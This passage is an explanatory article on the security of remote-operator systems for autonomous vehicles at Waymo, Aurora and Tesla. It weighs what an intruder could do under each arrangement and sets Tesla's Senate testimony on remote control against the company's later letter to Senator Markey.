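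| Arrangement | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|
| Advice | Give false answers, such as "the road is clear" |
| Release | Approve a dangerous proposal, or block a safe one |
| Remote takeover | Steer the vehicle within whatever limits its software enforces |
| Roadside recovery | Very little from a distance, but move a vehicle with a stolen controller |

Markey's phrase seems too strong for Waymo, the only company of the seven with staff overseas. Its agents cannot steer, and only its staff in the United States can use the tool that makes a car creep at 2 mph. But an intruder could still do harm by falsely telling a car that a school bus's signals are off, because the car might have no better evidence.

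Interiano wrote that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can remotely control a lorry on the road, because Aurora's system does not allow remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. If a vehicle has no remote control, an intruder cannot take it over that way, but the company also loses a way to move it when it is stuck. Anybody who could install different software might add remote control, so companies need to guard their update systems at least as carefully as their operators' desks.

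The number of vehicles an intruder can reach may matter more than the intruder's power over each one. Tesla says its operators cannot connect to cars whenever they like, and that internal software assigns each connection. If so, an intruder with one operator's account would reach only the cars assigned to that account, while someone who controlled the assignment software might reach the whole fleet.

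Even the power to stop vehicles is dangerous when it covers a whole fleet, because thousands of cars halting at once could block a city's ambulances. A company could let one operator stop a single vehicle immediately but require two people to stop the fleet. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, described a similar safeguard, a "two-man key" required to install software, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. However, finding a second person takes time, which may matter if the fleet has to leave an area because of a fire.

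### Tesla's statement to the Senate

At that hearing, on 4 February 2026, Moravy also told senators that the car's driving controls ("go, stop, steer") were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Tangermann (2026) quoted the remark in a discussion of remote operators in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Seven weeks later, Tesla wrote to Markey that its remote operators may temporarily take "direct vehicle control" and drive at up to 10 mph.

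Tesla had not added remote driving in the meantime, since two of its crashes with a remote operator driving happened before the hearing.

Moravy may have meant only that no outsider could reach the controls without Tesla's authorisation, since Finviz reported that he was answering a question about cyberattacks. According to the letter, the driving system also has to grant access before operators can drive, so their commands might go through a checking layer in the car instead of straight to the steering and brakes.

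Even so, an employee in Palo Alto who steers a car in Austin is accessing its controls from outside, whatever layers her commands pass through, so Moravy's statement was wrong as worded. It would have been consistent with the later letter if he had said that only authorised staff can access the controls, at low speed and when the car's system allows it.

The difference matters for security, because an intruder who gained an operator's access might also be able to drive the car. Tesla makes that access harder to gain by requiring operators to log in with a hardware security device. It also limits when they can take over, although its letter gives the condition as 2 mph or less in one answer and a stationary car in another. Either limit would stop an intruder from taking over a car at motorway speed if the car itself enforces it. An intruder could bypass a limit enforced only by the software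 at the operator's desk.
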